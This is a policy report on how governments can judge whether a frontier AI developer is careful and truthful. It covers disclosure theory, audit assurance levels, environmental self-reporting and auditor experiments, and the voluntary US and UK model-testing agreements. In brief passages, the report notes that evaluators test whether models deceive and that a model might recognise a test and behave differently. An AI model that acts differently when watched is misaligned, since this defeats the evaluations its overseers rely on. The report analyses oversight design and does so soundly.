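# How independent evaluation, accepted monitoring and joint verification affect government trust in a frontier AI developer

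## What a government needs to know about an AI developer, and what would count as evidence

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. It defines developers as the companies that train such models from scratch or substantially extend them. Because the boundary moves as the best models improve, a company can fall behind it if its own models don't improve.

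Governments have to decide whether an AI developer may export a model, whether a ministry should buy it, and whether the developer broke the law. Most of what an official would first want to know is held inside the company, such as how the model behaved during training, which tests it failed, who can access its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), and whether managers overrule the safety staff when a launch date is close. The company knows these things or could find them out, but the official usually can't. Economists call this asymmetric information, and they developed much of the relevant theory using the examples of used cars, diamonds and boxes of fruit.

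### Who is judging

"The government" is several offices with different jobs. The US export-control office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, decides which technology may leave the country and who may receive it. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does in Britain. Each US state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue a company that has misled or harmed the state's residents. Defence buyers want to know whether a product works, whether it is secure, and whether the supplier will permit the military's intended uses.

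These offices can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact without any of them being wrong. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software and writing attacks that exploit them. A defence buyer may see a reason to sign a contract, an export-control officer may see a reason to keep the model in the country, and an attorney general may have no interest unless the company told its customers something different. Some of their errors would also do more harm than others. A buyer who chooses badly can cancel the contract, but nobody can recall weights that a hostile state has already copied, so an export-control officer may reasonably demand more confidence before approving an export.

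In this report, government trust means an official body's belief that a developer is careful and truthful. These are two separate beliefs, since a company can be candid about sloppy work, or careful but evasive. Trust is also distinct from the evidence for it. An official may trust a company because a meeting went well, or distrust one with an excellent record.

Outsiders cannot observe a government's trust in a developer directly, so they have to infer it from what the government does. It might lift a restriction, inspect less often or award a contract if trust has risen, or demand more reports or file a lawsuit if trust has fallen. But all of these actions can have other causes. An agency may buy from a company it distrusts because no one else sells the product, and a new minister may lift a restriction for reasons unrelated to safety. Fewer inspections are perhaps the clearest sign of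 trust, though a budget cut could also explain them. The case that trust has changed is strongest when officials change course soon after receiving a particular piece of evidence, and cite it.

### Four routes to evidence

The easiest route is voluntary disclosure, in which a developer releases information about its models, incidents or practices without being legally required to. The standard example is the system card, a document that a developer publishes alongside a new model to describe how it tested the model.

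In an independent evaluation, people who do not work for the developer test its models or practices. An audit is a more demanding version in which outsiders use non-public information to check the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard.

Accepted monitoring is continuing observation by outsiders or officials that the developer has agreed to. One form is to have an evaluator work inside the company for a period, with access to its internal systems and staff. The agreement matters because the developer can often withdraw it.

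In coalition verification, several companies, evaluators or governments run checks jointly so that nobody has to take a single party's word. The obvious model is arms-control treaty verification.

The routes overlap in practice (an embedded evaluator who publishes a report is both evaluating and monitoring). A government can usefully distinguish them by whom it still has to trust. With disclosure, it relies on the developer for everything, including the claim that nothing is missing. With independent evaluation, it relies on the evaluator, and on the developer for whatever the evaluator could not see. Monitoring reduces that unseen part over time. With a coalition, the government relies on the members not all being wrong or dishonest at the same time.

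### Cheap talk and costly signals

A government may learn little by asking a developer whether it is careful. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable, and a statement such as "We take safety extremely seriously" meets all three conditions. *Lecture 4* of an MIT graduate course (Wolitzky, 2024) explains that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. This is the only possible outcome in some games, including those where the speaker always wants the same action whatever the truth is. Licensing closely resembles this case, because careful and careless developers both want the licence and so will both describe themselves as careful.

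A developer's word can still be useful to officials, depending on how far its interests overlap with theirs. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that talk does not generally lead to good outcomes but can sometimes be credible. If a developer warns an intelligence agency that foreign hackers are after its weights, it wants the agency to act when the warning is true and gains little from a false alarm. A company can therefore be a good source on threats to itself even if its statements about its own diligence are useless as evidence.

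A costly signal is an action that a careful company finds worth taking and a careless one does not. The standard example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, in which talented workers get more schooling than less talented ones, so employers can infer talent from schooling. For the signal to work, the action has to be harder on the careless company than on the careful one. A flat audit fee fails this test because both pay the same amount. Opening the incident logs works better because any developer that does so loses some staff time and secrecy, but a careless one also gets caught.

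Warranties can also provide evidence of quality that a buyer cannot check. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a car whose construction the buyer cannot check even after the sale, though the buyer can see whether it breaks down. If badly built cars break down more often, a guarantee against breakdown can substitute for a guarantee of quality, and buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could similarly promise in advance to pay, or to withdraw a model, if a defined event occurs, such as the theft of its weights. This works less well for the worst harms, which are rare enough that a careless company may go years without one, and large enough that no company could honour a guarantee against them.

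### Why silence should count against a company

Grossman's paper is better known for a different result, which Milgrom (1981) reached the same year in *Good News and Bad News*. Sellers who can prove what they say will end up disclosing everything, including bad news, even if no law requires it. Both economists assume that a seller may withhold facts but not lie about them.

Grossman gives the example of a sealed box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and the buyer knows that the seller knows. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the label is blank, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. The buyer assumes the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed, and a seller who foresees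 this gains nothing by being vague. The argument holds even for a monopolist, which faces no pressure from competitors to disclose, and this is relevant to an industry with only a handful of frontier developers.

Milgrom has in mind a salesman facing a customer, but he says that the interested party could equally be a regulated firm and the decision-maker a regulator. His proof is short. Call the product's quality *q*, the salesman's data *x*, and his report *r(x)*. The salesman always has the option of showing everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would:

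E[*q* | *x*] ≤ E[*q* | *r(x)*] for every *x*.

But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so the two quantities have the same mean across all possible data. Since one never falls below the other, they must be equal everywhere. The salesman's report therefore conceals nothing that matters to the buyer's decision. Economists call this unravelling. The seller with the best news speaks up, which makes silence look worse, so the seller with the next-best news speaks up too, and so on down.

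Real sellers do not behave as the argument predicts. If it held for AI, officials would treat every gap in a system card as bad news and developers would fill the gaps, which would solve most of the government's problem without further intervention. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) begins its review of the theory with the question of why sellers don't disclose everything, and several of the answers fit frontier AI rather well.

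Many claims are hard to check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which has no clear meaning and no obvious judge. Brundage and colleagues find that developers' claims about their safeguards are often more like the doctor's. They report that outside evaluators currently do mostly measurement and confirm few specific claims, partly because the companies have made few claims specific enough to confirm.

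Disclosure can also cause harm. Economists call information proprietary when releasing it could change the firm's future earnings, and *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) built on that idea to explain why managers disclose selectively. A full account of a training method, for example, would help a developer's competitors. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help somebody build one, and developers already withhold such details for that reason. Because developers can have legitimate reasons for silence, an official cannot treat silence alone as evidence that a developer is hiding bad results.

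The condition that seems to fail most often is that the audience knows what is missing. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", an assumption he acknowledges is extreme. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information even when releasing it would cost the firm nothing. *Certification Design with Common Values* restates his result as showing that when some sellers have no information about their own quality, sellers with bad information stay silent and pass for uninformed. To a ministry, a developer that never tested for a dangerous ability looks the same as one that tested for it, disliked the result and left it out.

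Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown. A small government office reading a long technical document is in roughly the same position, provided it is suspicious enough to make that assumption.

People often fail to treat silence as a bad sign. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders held private information and chose whether to reveal it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and the more they expected to get away with it, the more they withheld. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback on how their guesses turned out. Professional regulators may do better than the players of a simple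 game, but a government lacks that feedback when the products are new and serious failures are uncommon.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a regulator

A regulator can put this into numbers with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief when evidence arrives. Suppose the regulator thinks a developer has a 60% chance of being careful and a 40% chance of being careless. The pass rates below are invented for illustration.

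If every developer would make the same self-report, careful and careless companies are equally likely to make it, so the regulator's estimate stays at 60%. Milgrom calls this kind of news neutral because it leaves the listener's beliefs unchanged.

Now suppose an outside auditor examines the company, using an audit that careful developers pass 95% of the time and careless ones 70% of the time. The regulator divides the chance of a careful company passing by the total chance of a pass:

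(0.60 × 0.95) ÷ (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70) = 0.57 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 67%.

If careless developers pass only 20% of the time, the 0.70 becomes 0.20 and the answer rises to 88%. The regulator does the same calculation for a failed audit, using the failure rates.

| Evidence | Careful firms pass | Careless firms pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 100% | 100% | 60% | does not arise |
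| Lenient audit | 95% | 70% | 67% | 20% |
| Strict audit | 95% | 20% | 88% | about 9% |

Careful companies are equally likely to pass either audit, so the difference between 67% and 88% confidence after a pass comes entirely from how often careless companies pass. A government shown a certificate should ask for that rate. If it needs 80% confidence to grant a licence, a pass in the lenient audit cannot change its decision, however long the report is. But a failure, even in the lenient audit, lowers its confidence that the company is careful from 60% to 20%.

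Nor can a regulator expect an audit, before the result is in, to raise its trust on average. In the strict audit 65% of companies pass and 35% fail, and the two resulting beliefs, weighted by those shares, come back to 60%. The audit sorts companies. Companies know this, and they know something about themselves. A careful developer facing the strict audit can expect the regulator to end up at about 84% on average, and a careless one at about 24%. Under the lenient audit the figures are 65% and 53%. So the careful company should want the strict audit and the careless one should want the lenient audit, and a developer that volunteers for the strict one has sent a costly signal before the auditor arrives. The same arithmetic shows what happens if a company can choose an indulgent auditor. The pass rate for careless firms creeps up towards 95%, and the certificate decays into a self-report. (Experiments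 on who pays environmental auditors bear directly on this.)

The same reasoning applies when a developer publishes no result for a safety test. Suppose 60% of developers are careful, and 30% of both careful and careless developers never ran the test. Careful developers that ran it got good results and published them, while careless developers that ran it got bad results and withheld them. If a developer has published nothing, a regulator should put the chance that it is careful at 0.18 ÷ 0.58, or 31%. If the regulator knew that every developer had run the test, it should put that chance at zero. A regulator could therefore learn a lot from a reliable list of the tests a company ran, even without the results.

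### Grading the audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies based on its length, access and resistance to deception.

| Level and confidence | Duration | Typical access | What auditors can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Glaring gaps, basic failures of safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
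| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals, sample logs, internal safety documents, interviews across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Compromised monitoring, tampered hardware |
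| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs on all infrastructure, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1 the auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2 they reproduce a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, but they still assume nobody is actively deceiving them. They drop that assumption gradually over AAL-3 and AAL-4. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy a reader who believes the company would cheat at every opportunity, which is why Brundage and colleagues call it "treaty-grade".

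They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000–600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by the middle of that year with some investment. They thought AAL-3 was possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

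The levels describe what auditors can detect but don't give pass rates, so they can't be used directly in the calculation above. They do show that "careless" was too simple a category. A sloppy company and a deceitful one might both pass at AAL-1. AAL-2 should catch much of the sloppiness, but a company that hides things well could pass it nearly as often as an honest one. An official may therefore learn a great deal about haste from an AAL-2 certificate, but little about fraud.

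A government deciding whether to trust a developer needs to know about the company as a whole, but most of the available evidence is about individual models. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", where an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. For example, the flagship product may be well guarded while an internal research model with wider permissions is not, or the public product may be secure while the model's weights are poorly protected. Even a recent finding can become outdated when the developer changes a filter or connects a new tool.

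### Where assessments fell short at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment as it stood in December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, in the full sense they define, did not yet exist. A few engagements reached AAL-1, which they concede would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or would like to, and these organisations stand to gain if governments demand more audits. Not all the authors endorsed every claim. Still, most of the shortcomings they list concern access, time and contract terms, and a developer could dispute these with documents if the paper were wrong.

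Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer, who can send a model questions and read its answers. The deepest access reported also included limited internal documents, the model's written-out reasoning, versions with the safety training relaxed, private assurances from the company and one staff interview. Testing rarely lasted more than a few weeks and often lasted only days. Evaluators also faced obstacles such as tight limits on the number of queries, faults that appeared only after hours of testing, and models that changed halfway through. Companies often declined to promise that they would not train on the test questions, and such training could make the same test unreliable for the next model.

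The evaluations were also narrow in scope. Evaluators concentrated on what models could do and, increasingly, on whether models tended to deceive. They seldom looked at how a company made decisions, and the authors knew of no outside assessment that set out to examine a frontier developer's safety culture. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and developers frequently changed their systems afterwards without inviting evaluators back. These gaps make the assessments less useful to a government trying to decide whether the company itself is careful and truthful.

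Participation was voluntary, under confidential contracts that set the scope, the access and the right to publish. Regulators rarely saw the terms. An evaluator who wanted access to the next model had a reason to be lenient about the current one. Brundage and colleagues present this pressure as a risk and do not document a case of an evaluator yielding to it. But a regulator who reads a favourable report without seeing the contract cannot tell whether the evaluator was lenient.

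## Self-reporting and paid auditors in environmental regulation

Environmental regulators also rely on companies for information about the companies' own conduct, but they have an advantage over officials who deal with AI because an outsider with the right equipment can measure what comes out of a chimney or pipe. Researchers have used such measurements to find out whether regulators relax their scrutiny of companies that report their own violations, and whether those companies deserve the lighter treatment. They have also tested how honestly auditors report when paid by the companies they audit, and whether an industry's joint pledge reduced its members' pollution.

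### Companies that reported their own violations

Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives or reduces the penalty when a company discovers, reports and corrects its own violation of an environmental rule. The EPA can't inspect every facility all the time, so it would like to know which ones are policing themselves. But a company could also report a minor violation to look conscientious, and companies have used the policy more for breaches of reporting rules than for serious emissions.

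Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, asked whether a self-report was a reliable sign that a company was policing itself, and whether regulators treated it as one. They found that regulators did, shifting enforcement resources away from companies that had voluntarily reported violations. Those companies improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggested to Toffel and Short that the shift was justified.

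This is close to a direct measure of government trust, because regulators received a particular piece of evidence and then scrutinised the company less. A confession is also more credible than a simple assurance, because the regulator can check it and the company is admitting that it broke the law.

The effect does not seem to have extended to every company. In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short separated facilities with clean compliance records from those with worse ones. They found strong evidence that regulators reduced their scrutiny of the clean facilities and that these facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found no such evidence for the rest, though this does not show there was no effect. A self-report seems to have helped a company when it matched the record officials already had. When an AI developer such as OpenAI discloses an incident,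 officials have a much shorter record to compare it with.

Companies chose whether to disclose, which limits the study's ability to show that disclosure caused later improvements. A new plant manager who cares about pollution might both report old violations and fix leaking pipes, in which case the report did not cause the improvement. Researchers can match disclosers with similar facilities that did not disclose, but only on recorded characteristics, which rarely include a manager's attitude.

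A regulator can use self-reporting to decide which companies to inspect less if it predicts good behaviour, whatever the reason, but to improve companies by making them all self-report, it would need to know that reporting causes improvement. Self-reporting could also become a less reliable predictor once companies know that it reduces inspections, because careless companies would then have more reason to report minor violations.

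In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied what makes companies keep promises to police themselves, using US facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were less likely to follow through, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement.

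The two findings are in tension, because regulators reward a company for reporting its own violations by monitoring it less, but close monitoring is part of what makes companies keep their word. A regulator could reasonably visit such a company less often, but it would be unwise to stop visiting altogether.

### When the plant hires the auditor

An auditor's report should be more reliable than a company's own, but in most industries the company chooses and pays the auditor. In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up such a system for heavily polluting plants. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board.

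The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Each audit team needed people with specified scientific degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports and shut a plant that filed no report.

These rules left plants to hire and pay their own auditors. By the time Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied the system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that it produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost an estimated 40,000, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements. The board thought the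 reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to have the audit requirement thrown out on the grounds that the board was not following up on the reports, and lost.

Working with the board, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. The other half carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

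- **Random assignment.** The researchers allocated an auditor to each plant, so a firm no longer won business by being lenient.
- **Payment from a central pool.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from money raised for the study, whatever they found. This covered the cost of the average audit and left a small profit.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor.
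- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep auditing as before. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win business, even with re-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of an audit. By the same reasoning, a central fund for AI evaluators would do little if developers could still choose the evaluator.

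### What the re-checks found

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineering colleges to re-check a sample of plants still under the old system. For suspended particulate matter, the dust and droplets in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that range.

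An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just below the limit, because it passes without looking too good. The re-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to report a narrow pass than to take a proper sample and document how clean the plant was. The old system therefore also served the cleanest plants badly, because their reports looked much like those of other plants.

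The gap between auditors and re-checks was smaller for other pollutants but still large on average. The table gives approximate figures for all pollutants together, from the trial's last audit season.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the re-check | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Excess reported by auditors | 29 points | 5 points |

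The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors never reported a reading within the limit as over it, they passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit under the old system (29 percentage points out of 44) and about 14% under the reform. A "compliant" report would then raise a regulator's confidence that the true reading was within the limit from 56% to about 66% under the old system, and from 62% to about 92% under the reform.

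The reform made the same audit firms report more honestly, rather than attracting more honest firms. Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed group than at a plant under the old system. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed group still placed 39% of their particulate readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

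About six months after the last audits, average pollution from plants in the reformed group was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group. The drop came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The board's enforcement habits probably explain the pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10% of the time. It did so over 70% of the time when readings were more than ten times the limit, so an honest audit was a serious risk only for plants far over the limit.

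The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reporting. It depends partly on a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated drop in pollution from 0.21 standard deviations to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are real, because those plants had histories of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

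Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the trial provides much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of companies that chose their own treatment. But it tested the changes together as a package. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus itself mattered, though something else could have changed at the same time. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineering colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

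The trial also did not measure whether the board came to trust the auditors more. After the first year, the board received a summary of the auditors' accuracy, but not the detail it would have needed to punish particular plants. The dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution because they expected the board to believe the new reports.

The reform also did nothing about plants that avoided audits altogether. Each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group filed no report, despite the threat of closure. Some considered themselves exempt, and others took the risk. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest plants in the comparison group were especially likely to avoid audits. Avoidance would be a larger problem for voluntary AI audits, where a developer that declines faces no penalty.

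### A joint pledge without outside checks

An industry can also try to earn trust collectively. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded in 1989 with the Responsible Care programme. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

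The codes prescribed activities but let each company decide what results to aim for. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outside party had to verify the assessment, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

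King and Lenox described two possible effects of such a programme. Regular meetings might spread good methods and embarrass poor performers into improving. Alternatively, membership might act as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike, so a poor performer could join, enjoy the better reputation and make less effort.

They tested these predictions on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, using the emissions that facilities had to report to the EPA between 1987 and 1996. The association had 130 of these firms as members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, since a pound of arsenic is worse than a pound of rubbing alcohol, and added them up for each facility. They then compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of that size in that branch of the industry:

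relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

A positive score means a facility is dirtier than its peers. The study averaged these scores across each firm's facilities and tracked how the average changed from year to year.

The firms that joined tended to be large and well known. They were also dirtier than other firms in their branches of the industry, as you would expect if poor performers had more to gain from the programme's reputation. After 1990, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but the difference was small, about a tenth of the usual variation in a firm's yearly change. It was not statistically significant in a second analysis, which relied on firms that joined or left after the programme began. King and Lenox therefore call the finding that members improved more slowly "weakly supported". They are more confident that the programme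 did not make members improve faster.

Over the decade, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, but the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990 and by only about 2 among members. A government that looked only at the total would have missed this difference and might have credited the pledge. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the firms outside it.

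This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because the companies chose whether to join and reported their own emissions. If members reported more carefully than others, they would have looked dirtier at the start. If they also overstated their emissions in 1990, the slow improvement could mean that they had less left to clean up. The study did not cover accidents or worker safety, and members may have done better on those.

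King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute was backed by a federal regulator, to which it twice gave its own assessment of a member. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox hypothesise that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people outside the industry who know enough to judge each company.

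Responsible Care later moved partly in this direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a defender of the programme, who said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from governments or campaign groups and on impartial evaluation, often by third parties.

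### Where the comparison with AI breaks

The Gujarat reform worked because there is an agreed way to measure a pollutant. Two teams could sample the same outlet ten days apart with the same technology. A single mismatch might be chance, but an auditor whose readings were consistently lower than the re-checks was almost certainly misreporting. King and Lenox had a similar advantage. They note that they studied one of the most measured industries in a country with elaborate public reporting rules, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

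A model's tendency to deceive its users or exceed its instructions has no unit of measurement and no legal limit. Two honest evaluators could write different test questions and reach different conclusions, and a third evaluator would not necessarily settle who was right. If a regulator paid AI evaluators when their results matched a re-check, it would be rewarding agreement, which the evaluators could achieve by all running the same easy test.

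The plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their pollution controls for the day, which is one reason to make re-checks unannounced. Unannounced checks may not be enough for an AI model, which could recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

There are also too few frontier developers for a trial like the one in Gujarat. Assigning half of them to a reformed audit would reveal very little, because a single unusual company could account for any difference. Randomly assigning evaluators to developers could also be wasteful if an evaluator needs months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors must do a lot of initial work to learn about a client. They also note that reputation should discipline auditors better in a market with few competitors, although they think US experience suggests that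 reputation isn't enough without oversight.

Two competent inspectors should agree on some facts about an AI developer, such as whether the model the auditor tested is the one customers use, whether the company ran every test it lists, and how many employees can copy the weights. A regulator could re-check a random sample of such claims and penalise auditors who got them wrong, much as in Gujarat. But a developer could pass all these checks and still release a model that misbehaves.

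## Voluntary testing by the US and UK government institutes

A government that tests AI models itself avoids one problem with the audits in Gujarat, because taxpayers pay the testers, who lose no business by reporting bad results. But neither CAISI nor UK AISI can make a developer hand over a model, and both answer to governments that may have their own reasons to welcome or suppress a finding.

### How the institutes got access

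The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In the summer of 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered the institute early access to the company's next frontier model, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. On 29 August the institute announced formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave it access to major new models before and after release to assess their risks and work with the companies to reduce them. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that the agreements were not legally binding.

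The institute's staff worked from outside the companies. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls this a mistake. He helped set up the federal effort in 2023 and says the team had neither the money nor the access to work inside the companies.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, CAISI's new tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities, and looking for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*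 describes the core function, testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, as largely unchanged.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards would normally hide. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

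Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order on the same subject, according to sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times.

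The UK AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary arrangements. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI: to help governments understand AI's risks, and to help the developers make their systems more secure. These purposes can conflict, because a company has good reason to show its weaknesses to an evaluator that will keep them confidential until they are fixed, but less reason to show them to one that reports to the official deciding whether to restrict its product.

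### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. He had rejected a draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the final text as scaled back, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the draft nearly identical to the final text.

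The testing provisions in Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to produce two things.

The first is a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. The order does not provide for tests of biological or chemical risks, or any examination of how a company behaves.

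The second is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered model. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The law firm King & Spalding describes the window as 30 days before public release, but in the text the window comes before the release to partners, which may be earlier.

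The order also bars using this section to require a licence or approval for new models. In a post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all, saying such overreach would chill "free speech and innovation".

Lawyers and critics doubted that participation would feel optional. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates substantial institutional machinery. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the government pressured developers without a clear legal basis in the order's first eight weeks, and that developers probably thought resisting would be worse for them than complying. She cites a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 during that period.

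If she is right, officials learn little about a developer from its participation alone. When all the leading US developers take part, some of them under pressure, a careless company will sign up as readily as a careful one, so officials can learn only from the test results.

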